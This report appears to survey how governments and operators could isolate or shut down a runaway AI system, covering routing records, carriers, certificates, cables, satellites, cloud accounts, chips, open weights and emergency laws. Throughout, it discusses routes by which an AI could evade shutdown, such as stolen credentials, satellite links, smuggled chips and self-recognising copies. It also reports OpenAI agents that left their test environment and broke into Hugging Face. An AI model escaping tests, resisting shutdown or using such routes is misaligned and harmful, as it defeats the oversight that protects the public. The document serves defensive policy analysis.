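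### What happens when a record goes wrong

An accidental test came at 09:30 UTC on 18 March 2025, when APNIC signed North Korea's first such record. The record allowed only larger blocks than the four that the country's sole internet provider was announcing, so all four routes became invalid. Within minutes many international carriers were rejecting them, according to Kentik (2025), a network-monitoring company. The carriers acted without an order because they had already set their routers to reject invalid routes.

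In January 2024, an intruder did something similar on purpose to the Spanish operator Orange España. The intruder changed the company's RPKI settings, which made many of its routes invalid and part of its network unreachable. Kentik's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* observed that by then, being invalid cut a route's spread by half or more.

More recent measurements found a larger loss in some cases. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 73 blocks of IPv6 addresses (the newer type) that lost their authorisation although the networks announcing them had changed nothing. In 66 cases the authorisation moved to another network, and in 7 the only remaining records said that no network could announce the block. Public monitoring points saw the valid routes in a median of 256 networks and the invalid ones in a median of 17, a fall of 93%.

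Only eight networks announced those 73 blocks, and in the two cases Tian and colleagues describe in detail, the network reached the internet through a single carrier. A large cloud company would be much harder to isolate. In another case, IBM's cloud network announced an invalid route, and 53.4% of the researchers' test paths still led to it. The route could bypass carriers that filter out invalid routes, because IBM connects directly to many other networks and is present at 54 exchange points.

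A single carrier that doesn't filter out invalid routes can also misdirect traffic from many networks that do. Tian and colleagues describe an invalid route that appeared in only 55 networks, while a valid route for a larger block containing the same addresses appeared in 259. More than half the test paths still followed the invalid route. Routers prefer the most specific route they know, so a carrier along the way that had accepted the invalid route diverted traffic that other networks had sent along the valid one.

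As an emergency measure, a contradictory record is fast and fairly strong against a small network, but its reach against a large one is uncertain. It is also less precise than seizing a name. Networks generally ignore announcements for fewer than 256 IPv4 addresses, so 256 is the smallest block anyone can cut off this way, and a cloud firm may have hundreds of unrelated customers in a block that size. Cooper and colleagues also found that recovery can fail. If a network stores its own records at an address inside the blocked range, others may be unable to fetch the corrected record that would unblock it, and someone has to fix the problem by hand.

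The method becomes more powerful as more networks publish records and filter by them. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a count by the carrier Hurricane Electric, which found that records covered 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 announced blocks on 29 June 2026. The largest change was in China, where coverage rose from 4% in April to 81% in July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. That rise alone lifted coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%. China's national registry publishes these records, but its certificate authority sits below that of APNIC, which is subject to Australian law. China has therefore gained protection against hijacked routes but also, at least on paper, some exposure to a foreign registry, though its own carriers could ignore a hostile record.

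BGPsec is a separate protocol from RPKI but uses the same certificates. Under BGPsec, every network along a path signs the route announcement as it passes. Vermeer suggests that revoking the certificates of the largest carriers could make their addresses invisible to other networks, but acknowledges that this would work only where networks use BGPsec, and very few do. In a 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested an early version. Today, the same revocation would mostly change routes from valid to unknown, and unknown routes still work.

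### The large carriers

Carriers decide which routes to accept, whatever the records say. The largest, known as tier 1 networks, reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with one another and pay nobody to carry it. There is no official list, but most unofficial ones include the American companies Lumen, AT&T, Verizon, Cogent, Zayo and GTT. They also include Arelion of Sweden, NTT of Japan, Tata Communications of India, Deutsche Telekom of Germany, Orange of France, Sparkle of Italy and Telxius of Spain. China's three huge state-owned carriers depend more on other carriers for connections abroad.

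A government can order a carrier under its jurisdiction to disconnect a customer or to ignore a particular network's route announcements. Engineers can make the change in minutes, but the target keeps any other paths it has. A small hosting company with one American carrier would go offline, but a cloud firm with dozens of connections would hardly slow down.

The carriers can do most when they act together. If every tier 1 network withdrew all its routes at once, Vermeer writes, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. The American carriers alone could perhaps cut the United States off from other countries, but that would be a poor way to deal with an AI system running inside the country.

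Joint action against a single network is more plausible, and RPKI already comes close to it. An older Kentik post lists Arelion, NTT, Cogent, Lumen and GTT among the carriers that reject invalid routes, with Zayo about to join them. If one registry published a record that contradicted a network's routes, Swedish, Japanese and American companies would therefore reject those routes simultaneously, without their governments having to agree. But the carriers adopted this filtering voluntarily, to prevent accidents and hijacks. They could switch it off, or make an exception for a particular network, if they came to see the records as a political tool.

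### Certificates

Certificates give governments the least control over a machine, because an AI system may not need them. The United States has strong jurisdiction over certificates. The largest issuer, Let's Encrypt, is a service of a California non-profit, and most of the other big issuers are also American, as are the four main software makers that decide which issuers to trust.

An order could require an issuer to revoke one site's certificate. Industry rules require revocation within 24 hours if someone has stolen the site's key, and within five days for many other faults. Some browsers do not detect the revocation promptly. Most browsers no longer check each certificate with the issuer, and instead download lists of revoked certificates that may be incomplete. Many will load the page if they can't complete the revocation check.

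An issuer can also refuse to renew a certificate. Since March 2026 new certificates last at most 200 days, and those from Let's Encrypt normally last 90 or fewer, so a refusal takes effect over weeks or months. In the meantime the site can apply to many other authorities, some of them outside the United States. Cooper and colleagues point out that almost any authority can issue a certificate for any website, whereas only the organisations above a network in the RPKI hierarchy can certify its addresses.

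Browser makers can go further and reject an issuer altogether. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and the company was bankrupt within a month. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its own websites, had to take over the company's operations while it found replacements.

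Even that step affects only software that consults the browser makers' lists. A program can carry its own list of trusted keys, as many business applications do, and two copies of an AI system could recognise each other's keys without any outside authority. Revocation is more useful for protecting victims. If an agent steals a bank's key, revoking the certificate makes it harder for the agent to impersonate the bank to its customers.

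### Two accidental shutdowns

No government has tried to remove a global company from the internet's routing system, but Facebook accidentally removed itself on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, its engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the company's internal long-distance network, and the command disconnected all its data centres. A program meant to catch such errors had a bug and let the command through.

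Facebook's DNS servers were designed to withdraw their own routes if they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that the fault was local. When all of them lost contact at once, they all withdrew their routes. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared worldwide within minutes, because the company told resolvers to keep its addresses only briefly. Resolvers can keep root zone records for 48 hours.

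The outage lasted about six hours, although the original mistake was simple. Engineers couldn't log in remotely because the network was down, and many of their internal tools relied on the missing DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. They then restored services gradually, fearing that a surge in electricity demand would cause new failures.

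The other accident began at a carrier, CenturyLink (now Lumen). On 30 August 2020 it sent a faulty rule to routers across its network through Flowspec, a tool that lets an operator distribute traffic filters quickly, usually to block an attack. The rule interfered with BGP. Engineers at Cloudflare suggested that each router was caught in a loop in which it received the rule, lost its BGP connections, restarted them and received the rule again.

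The CenturyLink failure lasted about five hours and disrupted companies that hadn't caused it. Many CenturyLink customers had a second carrier and tried to move their traffic to it by withdrawing their routes from CenturyLink. CenturyLink's routers kept announcing those routes to the rest of the internet, so traffic still arrived at a network that couldn't deliver it. Other large carriers eventually cut their links to CenturyLink, at its request, to stop this. Cloudflare measured a 3.5% drop in global internet traffic.

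In Doyle and colleagues' terms, Facebook's network failed off and CenturyLink's failed on. When Facebook's routes disappeared, other networks kept working, though their resolvers had to handle a flood of repeated requests for Facebook's names. CenturyLink's faulty routes drew in traffic that could have gone another way. An order to isolate a network is therefore safer if the operator withdraws the network's routes cleanly than if the operator leaves them in place and discards the traffic.

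A carrier might also use Flowspec to carry out an urgent order against an AI system. A hastily written filter could cause an outage like CenturyLink's, and could do so at several carriers at once if they all received the same instructions. Facebook's outage suggests a different risk in isolating a data centre where an AI system is running. The machines inside would keep running, and the people who need to shut the system down may be locked out unless they have a separate way in.

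## Who controls cables, exchange points, satellites, cloud services and AI chips

Operators can change domain names, routes and certificates remotely. Cables, satellites and computers are physical property, so a state can also seize them, cut their power or stop anyone from building them. Ownership is more concentrated in the infrastructure closer to the AI model. More than 600 cable systems cross the seabed, but five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

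### Undersea cables

Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counted 607 undersea cable systems in service in September 2026 and another 102 planned. The latest wall map from TeleGeography (2026), the research firm where Burdette works, shows 1,893 landing stations, the sites near the coast where cables join networks on land. The number of cables varies widely by region. Only 14 systems cross the Atlantic, and Tonga's cash machines stopped working when a volcanic eruption broke its cable.

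Cables break often. In a report to the US Congress, TeleGeography puts the number of faults at roughly 200 a year, or about four a week, mostly from accidents such as dragged anchors. With about 600 systems, each has a fault every three years on average, so operators routinely arrange other routes. If a state shut one cable, the affected networks would reroute their traffic as they do after a fault.

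A station operator can shut down a cable without cutting it by switching off the lasers that send light through the fibres. This takes minutes and is easy to reverse. Either of the countries a cable connects can shut it down, so keeping it open requires both. A small island could therefore cut itself off with one order, whereas the United States would have to contact the operators of 96 active cables.

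The Federal Communications Commission licenses cable landings in the United States, and a committee of security agencies known as Team Telecom reviews applications with foreign involvement. Other countries have similar licensing bodies, such as India's Department of Telecommunications. Licensing gives a state the most influence before a cable opens. In 2020 Google and Facebook dropped plans to connect a new Pacific cable to Hong Kong after Team Telecom objected, although much of the cable already lay on the seabed. They kept the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines.

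In an emergency, officials would need to know who can give an order, and this is often unclear. TeleGeography complains that no single American agency is in charge of cables, and quotes a British report that found "palpable uncertainty" about which UK department has jurisdiction.

A few content companies now use 74% of the world's international capacity. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invest heavily in new cables and dominate the cloud business, so one American company may own both the data centre where an AI system runs and part of the cable that carries its traffic.

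Four companies build most of the world's cables: SubCom of the United States, ASN of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China. American pressure has largely confined HMN Tech to East Asia and Africa. Such pressure influences who builds the network over many years, but it would be useless in an emergency lasting days.

On 6 September 2025 several cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, probably because a commercial ship dragged its anchor. Connections slowed in countries including India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers that traffic crossing the Middle East would take longer, but other traffic was unaffected. It rerouted the affected traffic in hours, although repairing cables at sea typically takes weeks.

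As in the ring of ten networks after its hub closed, paths became longer and lines more crowded, but there were few complete disconnections. Vermeer is therefore pessimistic about physically disconnecting the internet to stop a rogue AI. A shutdown might slow the AI's spread and coordination, but it would severely disrupt essential services and would not be fully effective, because the internet has too many alternative paths.

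### Exchange points and private links

Public directories list more than a thousand internet exchange points, where networks connect through a shared switch. A government could order an exchange's operator to turn off the switch, but the largest networks would lose little because they also connect to each other privately. They run cables directly between their routers, often inside the same building as the exchange, bypassing the switch.

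Big content companies also place storage servers inside internet providers' networks, so a popular film may travel only a few kilometres to the viewer without passing through an exchange. Closing an exchange would therefore do most harm to small local networks that can't afford private links, and least harm to a cloud firm hosting an AI system. Closing the whole building would also break the private links, but it would disconnect every other tenant.

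The old claim that 70% of the world's internet traffic passes through northern Virginia is doubtful, partly because private links and local storage make such a share almost impossible to measure from outside. An exchange there handled a large part of the traffic in the 1990s, when the internet had few others. The region still has an exceptional concentration of data centres, but that is evidence of where companies store and process data, not of the route most traffic takes.

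### Satellites

Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, can keep people online after their government has shut down every cable and carrier in the country. A customer's dish sends data to a satellite, which can pass it by laser through other satellites to a ground station in another country. A government can refuse SpaceX a licence, confiscate dishes or jam their signals, as Iran has done, but it cannot close a ground station abroad.

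Satellites could not carry a large country's normal traffic. TeleGeography says that cables carry over 99% of intercontinental data, and cites an estimate that moving data by cable is 2,800 times cheaper than by satellite. But an AI system needs much less capacity than a country. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 8 trillion bits. A dish receiving 200 million bits a second would download it in about 11 hours. Sending the same file at 20 million bits a second would take more than four and a half days. A short instruction to an agent already in place would take less than a second to send.

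SpaceX could close this gap in a national cut-off, because it can identify and disable individual dishes. In October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 dishes near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar. Disabling dishes is much more precise than shutting off a cable, though SpaceX had to know which ones to target.

The same control makes governments dependent on one company's judgement. In 2022 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The United States has jurisdiction over SpaceX and could order it to act, but most other countries can only ask. The whole network can also fail. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours, including for users who had bought it as a backup.

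### What a cloud provider can stop

Three American companies received 61% of the world's $168 billion in spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, while Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year, and companies that were barely in this market before, such as Anthropic and SpaceX, now rent out computing too. These figures don't show how many machines each company controls, but they suggest that the United States could reach many of the world's businesses by giving orders to a few firms.

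A cloud provider can act against one account, one machine or a whole region. Suspending an account prevents the customer from renting new machines or opening stored files. The provider must also stop the customer's existing machines, because a running program may not need to log in again. Microsoft has cut off particular foreign customers in this way.

Stopping a single machine is still more precise. The provider can cut its network connection and keep a copy of its memory so investigators can see what the AI system was doing. Closing a region, a group of data centres in one area, affects everyone who uses it. This makes sense mainly if the provider can't tell which accounts the AI system controls, which could happen if the system has stolen the passwords of many legitimate customers.

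No provider has closed a region to stop an AI system, but an accidental failure nearly shut down Amazon Web Services' (AWS) northern Virginia region in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure lasted from 11:48 pm on 19 October until 2:20 pm the next day, Pacific time. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which uses measurements from outside Amazon, puts it at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

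The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. InfoQ (2025) quotes Amazon as saying the cause was a "latent race condition", a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to run in an unlucky order. Two copies of a program were updating DynamoDB's DNS records. One was running late and replaced a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses.

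The database recovered in under three hours, but the services that depended on it took longer. The system that manages Amazon's servers had built up a backlog and became overloaded while working through it. Customers had trouble starting new machines for much of the day, although machines already running stayed up. Some customers elsewhere also had problems, because certain worldwide functions, including changes to user permissions, relied on northern Virginia. Businesses with working copies of their systems in other regions could move their traffic there, but many had no such copies.

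The effects of this outage were almost the opposite of what stopping an AI system would require. Existing copies of a model in the region could have kept running, while companies lost the messaging tools their staff might have used to organise a response. The permissions problem is perhaps more worrying, since defenders need to change permissions to lock an intruder out. A planned closure could stop the running machines first and avoid some of these effects, but not all of them, because customers often do not know which of their suppliers depend on which region.

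### Cloudflare's failures

Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their users, failed on 18 November 2025 after its engineers changed the permissions on a database. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sends this file to all its machines every few minutes. The software that handles web traffic crashed when the new version exceeded a fixed size limit.

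Visitors to X, ChatGPT and many other sites saw error messages from about 11:20 UTC. For a while the file alternated between good and bad versions, so the service kept recovering and failing, and engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

Like CenturyLink in 2020, Cloudflare continued to announce its routes during its failure, so requests still reached machines that answered with errors. Some customers tried to switch their sites away from Cloudflare but could not log in because the login page used one of the failed services.

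A shorter failure on 5 December 2025 may be more instructive for emergency planning, because Cloudflare was acting with the same haste that an urgent order to block an AI agent would require. It was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An engineer turned off an internal testing tool through a system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds rather than gradually. This exposed an old bug, and for about 25 minutes errors affected roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

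### Who has the AI chips

The world had AI computing power equal to around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips in spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The H100 is a widely used AI chip from 2022, and researchers often measure other chips by how many H100s would match their speed.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI also calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The two figures for China differ partly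 because the methods differ, and the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The United States has two grounds for jurisdiction over most AI computing, since most of the chips are on its soil and most of the owners are American. It also claims jurisdiction over foreign data centres that use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, requires licences to export advanced chips to many destinations. For companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the requirement depends on where the company is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates.

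Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid much of this by renting cloud computers outside China, which Epoch AI noted was generally legal, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in those countries or Macau. It also covers data centres that start serving such customers after receiving the chips. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

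Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a large job between buildings.

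The rule gives the US government a reason to demand information that would be useful in an AI emergency. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. An earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed case-by-case approval of some Nvidia chips for China under similar conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must describe how the buyer checks its customers and name any intended remote users in certain countries.

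Such records could help officials find the person behind a suspicious account, but they would not help much if an AI agent had taken over the account of a real, properly identified business.

Export controls also work slowly. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs to buy new American chips every year, but it does not turn off chips the operator already has. BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, which could give them another reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

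Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

For now, a government that wants to shut down AI chips abroad needs the help of the people who run the data centre. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technical readiness of the measures that a remote shutdown would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing limits on whole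 sites. But they gave their lowest rating, for ideas without working prototypes, to building location checks and usage limits securely into the chips. Nvidia has since developed optional software that shows data centre owners where their chips are, but says its chips contain no kill switch.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can withdraw the model by refusing to run it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 when the American government used export controls against them. If the developer will not act, a state can turn to the cloud companies that host the model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The state would have to reach every company that hosts a copy, but it could identify them from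 the developer's contracts.

Withdrawal stops the model from making further decisions, but victims still have to clean up whatever an agent left behind. It also takes the model away from everyone using it for legitimate work, perhaps including the defenders.

None of this works for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people who had already downloaded the model kept it and passed it on. A government could order an American hosting site to delete a dangerous model, which would slow new downloads but would not remove existing copies.

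At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments may therefore have only months before anyone with enough chips can use something similar, unless the developers of open models deliberately leave it out. Barnett and colleagues conclude that authorities would find it very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights after publication, and that most plans for a halt depend on limiting their release. According to Morrison Foerster, however, the export rule of November 2026 removed an American export category for AI model weights that dated from January 2025. That category had never covered published weights.

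Control over chips is then the main remaining way to limit an open model, and its effectiveness depends on how many chips each copy needs. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. Standard servers hold eight chips, so one copy needs two servers, which leaves some memory for computation. At 16 chips per copy, the amount of computing power set as the American threshold for remote use could run about 47 copies, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips could run about 41,000. These counts are rough because both figures are in H100-equivalents, which measure speed rather than memory.

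Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in large, conspicuous buildings, and a government with jurisdiction over a few companies could stop much of this training. Running one copy of the model takes two servers that fit in a single rack and use about as much electricity as 15 American homes, and smaller open models run on a laptop.

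## What governments may lawfully order, and what national shutdowns did

Most governments can lawfully cut off communications on their own territory, and some have disconnected nearly a whole country within hours. Far fewer governments have a clear legal power to order a single AI system to be stopped. A government facing an AI emergency today would probably have to rely on laws written for wars, riots and trade disputes.

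### International law

The main treaty is the constitution of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, to which almost every state belongs. Under Article 34, a member may cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency, provided it follows its own law. A state that stops a telegram must normally tell the office that sent it, but the article requires no notice for other private communications, which would include an AI agent's traffic.

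Article 35 is broader and lets a member suspend its international service entirely or only for certain connections or kinds of traffic, including traffic that only passes through the country. The member must immediately notify all other members through the ITU's secretary-general, but it needs nobody's consent, and the article sets no time limit. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users for damages.

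The treaty also imposes duties that weigh against a shutdown. Members must safeguard the international channels in their jurisdiction, and international services must give "absolute priority" to messages about safety of life. A total shutdown would be hard to reconcile with that priority, but the treaty leaves disputes to negotiation or arbitration, which would take far longer than the emergency.

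Human rights law is stricter. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, for a purpose the covenant lists, such as national security or public order, and only as far as necessary. In a proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some rights, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

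Courts have applied these tests to internet restrictions. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey, which had blocked all of Google Sites to keep users from one page and so cut off an unrelated academic's website. In 2020 a West African regional court found Togo's 2017 internet shutdowns unlawful, partly because no national law authorised them.

People who share a network with an AI system have a right to free expression, although the system itself has no recognised right to it. Suspending one cloud account would affect few of these people. A government that shut down a national network would have to show that narrower measures could not have worked, probably to a court months or years later.

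### American emergency powers

People who talk about an American "internet kill switch" usually mean section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or any "other national emergency". The president may close wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The power over wire expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner.

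Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* counts mobile phone networks as radio and internet networks as wire. On that reading, in an AI emergency short of a threat of war, the president could close every mobile mast in the country but no fibre cable. That would cut off much of the public but hardly affect a model in a data centre.

Even if there is a threat of war, it is unclear whether a cloud data centre is a "facility or station for wire communication", since it processes data as well as transmitting it. No court has decided whether a program that no enemy controls can create a threat of war. *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* recounts that in 2010 a Senate committee took the section to mean that the president could "shut a network down". But Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission acknowledged that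 the section "has not been directly applied to the internet", according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

According to Georgetown Law's summary of her article, Laura West argues that existing powers are wholly inadequate for quarantining computers or parts of the internet after a massive cyberattack. Rep. Eshoo's office, in its summary of a 2020 bill, the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, warned instead that an order for internet providers to stop operating indefinitely could cut Americans off, even though the internet has no single switch. Both could be right, because section 706 lets a president close facilities but contains no procedure for isolating one dangerous customer.

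The notes to the statute suggest that a president has invoked these war powers at least once. They list an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, which President Truman revoked in 1947. The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, however, wrote in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that no president had ever invoked them. The notes also show that Congress added the power over wire on 26 January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which is fast for a legislature but would be far too slow for an AI system that copies itself in hours.

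The penalties are also out of date. The maximum fine for a company that wilfully defies an order is usually $5,000, though an individual can go to prison for a year. The law entitles owners to compensation if the government takes over their facilities, but not if it closes them.

A less well-known procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), applies only to wireless networks. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, a federal communications body approved it in March 2006 for shutting down and restoring service in a national crisis. State homeland security advisers or officials at the Department of Homeland Security decide whether to cut service. A federal coordinating centre then asks a set of prepared questions to check that the shutdown is necessary.

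EPIC requested the document in 2012, a year after San Francisco's regional transit agency, BART, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to hinder a protest. The Department of Homeland Security first said it could find no such record. A district court ordered the document's release in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2015, accepting that publication "could reasonably be expected to endanger individuals' lives or physical safety", according to the Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). Homeland Security released a version with parts blacked out, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

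The courts ruled only on whether the public could read SOP 303, so the legality of a shutdown under it remains untested. SOP 303 covers wireless networks, so it would do little against an AI system in a data centre, which uses fibre. But it includes a way to confirm that a shutdown order is justified and a plan for restoring service, and an AI procedure would need both.

American sanctions reach further abroad. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the United States and then forbid dealings with foreign companies. An order could stop American cloud firms from serving a foreign company that refused to shut down a dangerous model. The law is poorly suited to a runaway American model, because that threat would come from inside the country. It also exempts "informational materials", and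 in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block an attempt to ban TikTok. No court has settled whether model weights that anyone can download are informational materials.

The legal basis for the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 is also unclear, because the Commerce Department neither published the order nor stated its basis. Such controls can get a willing company to act within hours, but they were not designed to stop a program that is already running.

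### France, India and China

During riots in New Caledonia in May 2024, the French government had the local public telecom operator block TikTok across the territory for two weeks. France's highest administrative court annulled the decision in April 2025, more than ten months after the block ended. The court accepted that a government may block a service in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time and only if no less drastic measure is immediately available. The government had imposed a total block with no end date and had not looked for alternatives first.

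India has a more detailed procedure, which its officials use often. Under rules issued in 2024, the top home-affairs official of the national or a state government can suspend telecom services in a public emergency or for public safety. The order must give reasons, name the area and last at most 15 days, and a committee must review it within five days. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that indefinite suspensions were unlawful and that governments must publish their orders. The campaign group Access Now still counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024. Indian carriers know how to carry out such an order quickly, but the order disconnects everyone in a district and cannot single out one program.

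China's Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to temporarily restrict network communications in particular regions to protect national security or deal with a major public-security incident. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve the restriction. Before this law existed, the government cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots in 2009.

### Laws written for AI

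*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law address a system while it is operating. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it.

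Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must provide this, and the people who oversee the system's use press the button. No public authority has the power to press it or to order someone else to do so, and the act does not define a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

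Separately, the European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could take a model off the European market but would not affect stolen copies.

Korea comes closer to a government stop order. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company may be required to use a function it was not required to build. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, without a dedicated institution,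 could work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system.

After a serious incident, Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for. It is a planning document and gives no agency a specific power to stop an AI system. China's binding rules mostly concern illegal content. But since July 2026, providers of human-like chatbots who discover a major security threat have had to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

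US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not enacted it when Perez wrote in October. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

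The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers other people access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used a system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

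The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A covered incident is sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring system, or loss of control. The bill defines loss of control as the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. This definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and read literally, it might cover many ordinary malfunctions.

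The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is 4,000 times the usual maximum fine for a company under section 706.

The bill would suit an incident involving a single provider well, but it has gaps. The secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, even if one was clearly about to happen. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test, but they had left their test environment, so lawyers could dispute whether the break-in would have counted. The order goes to the company that offers the AI system, so it would not bind a cloud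 firm unknowingly hosting a stolen copy.

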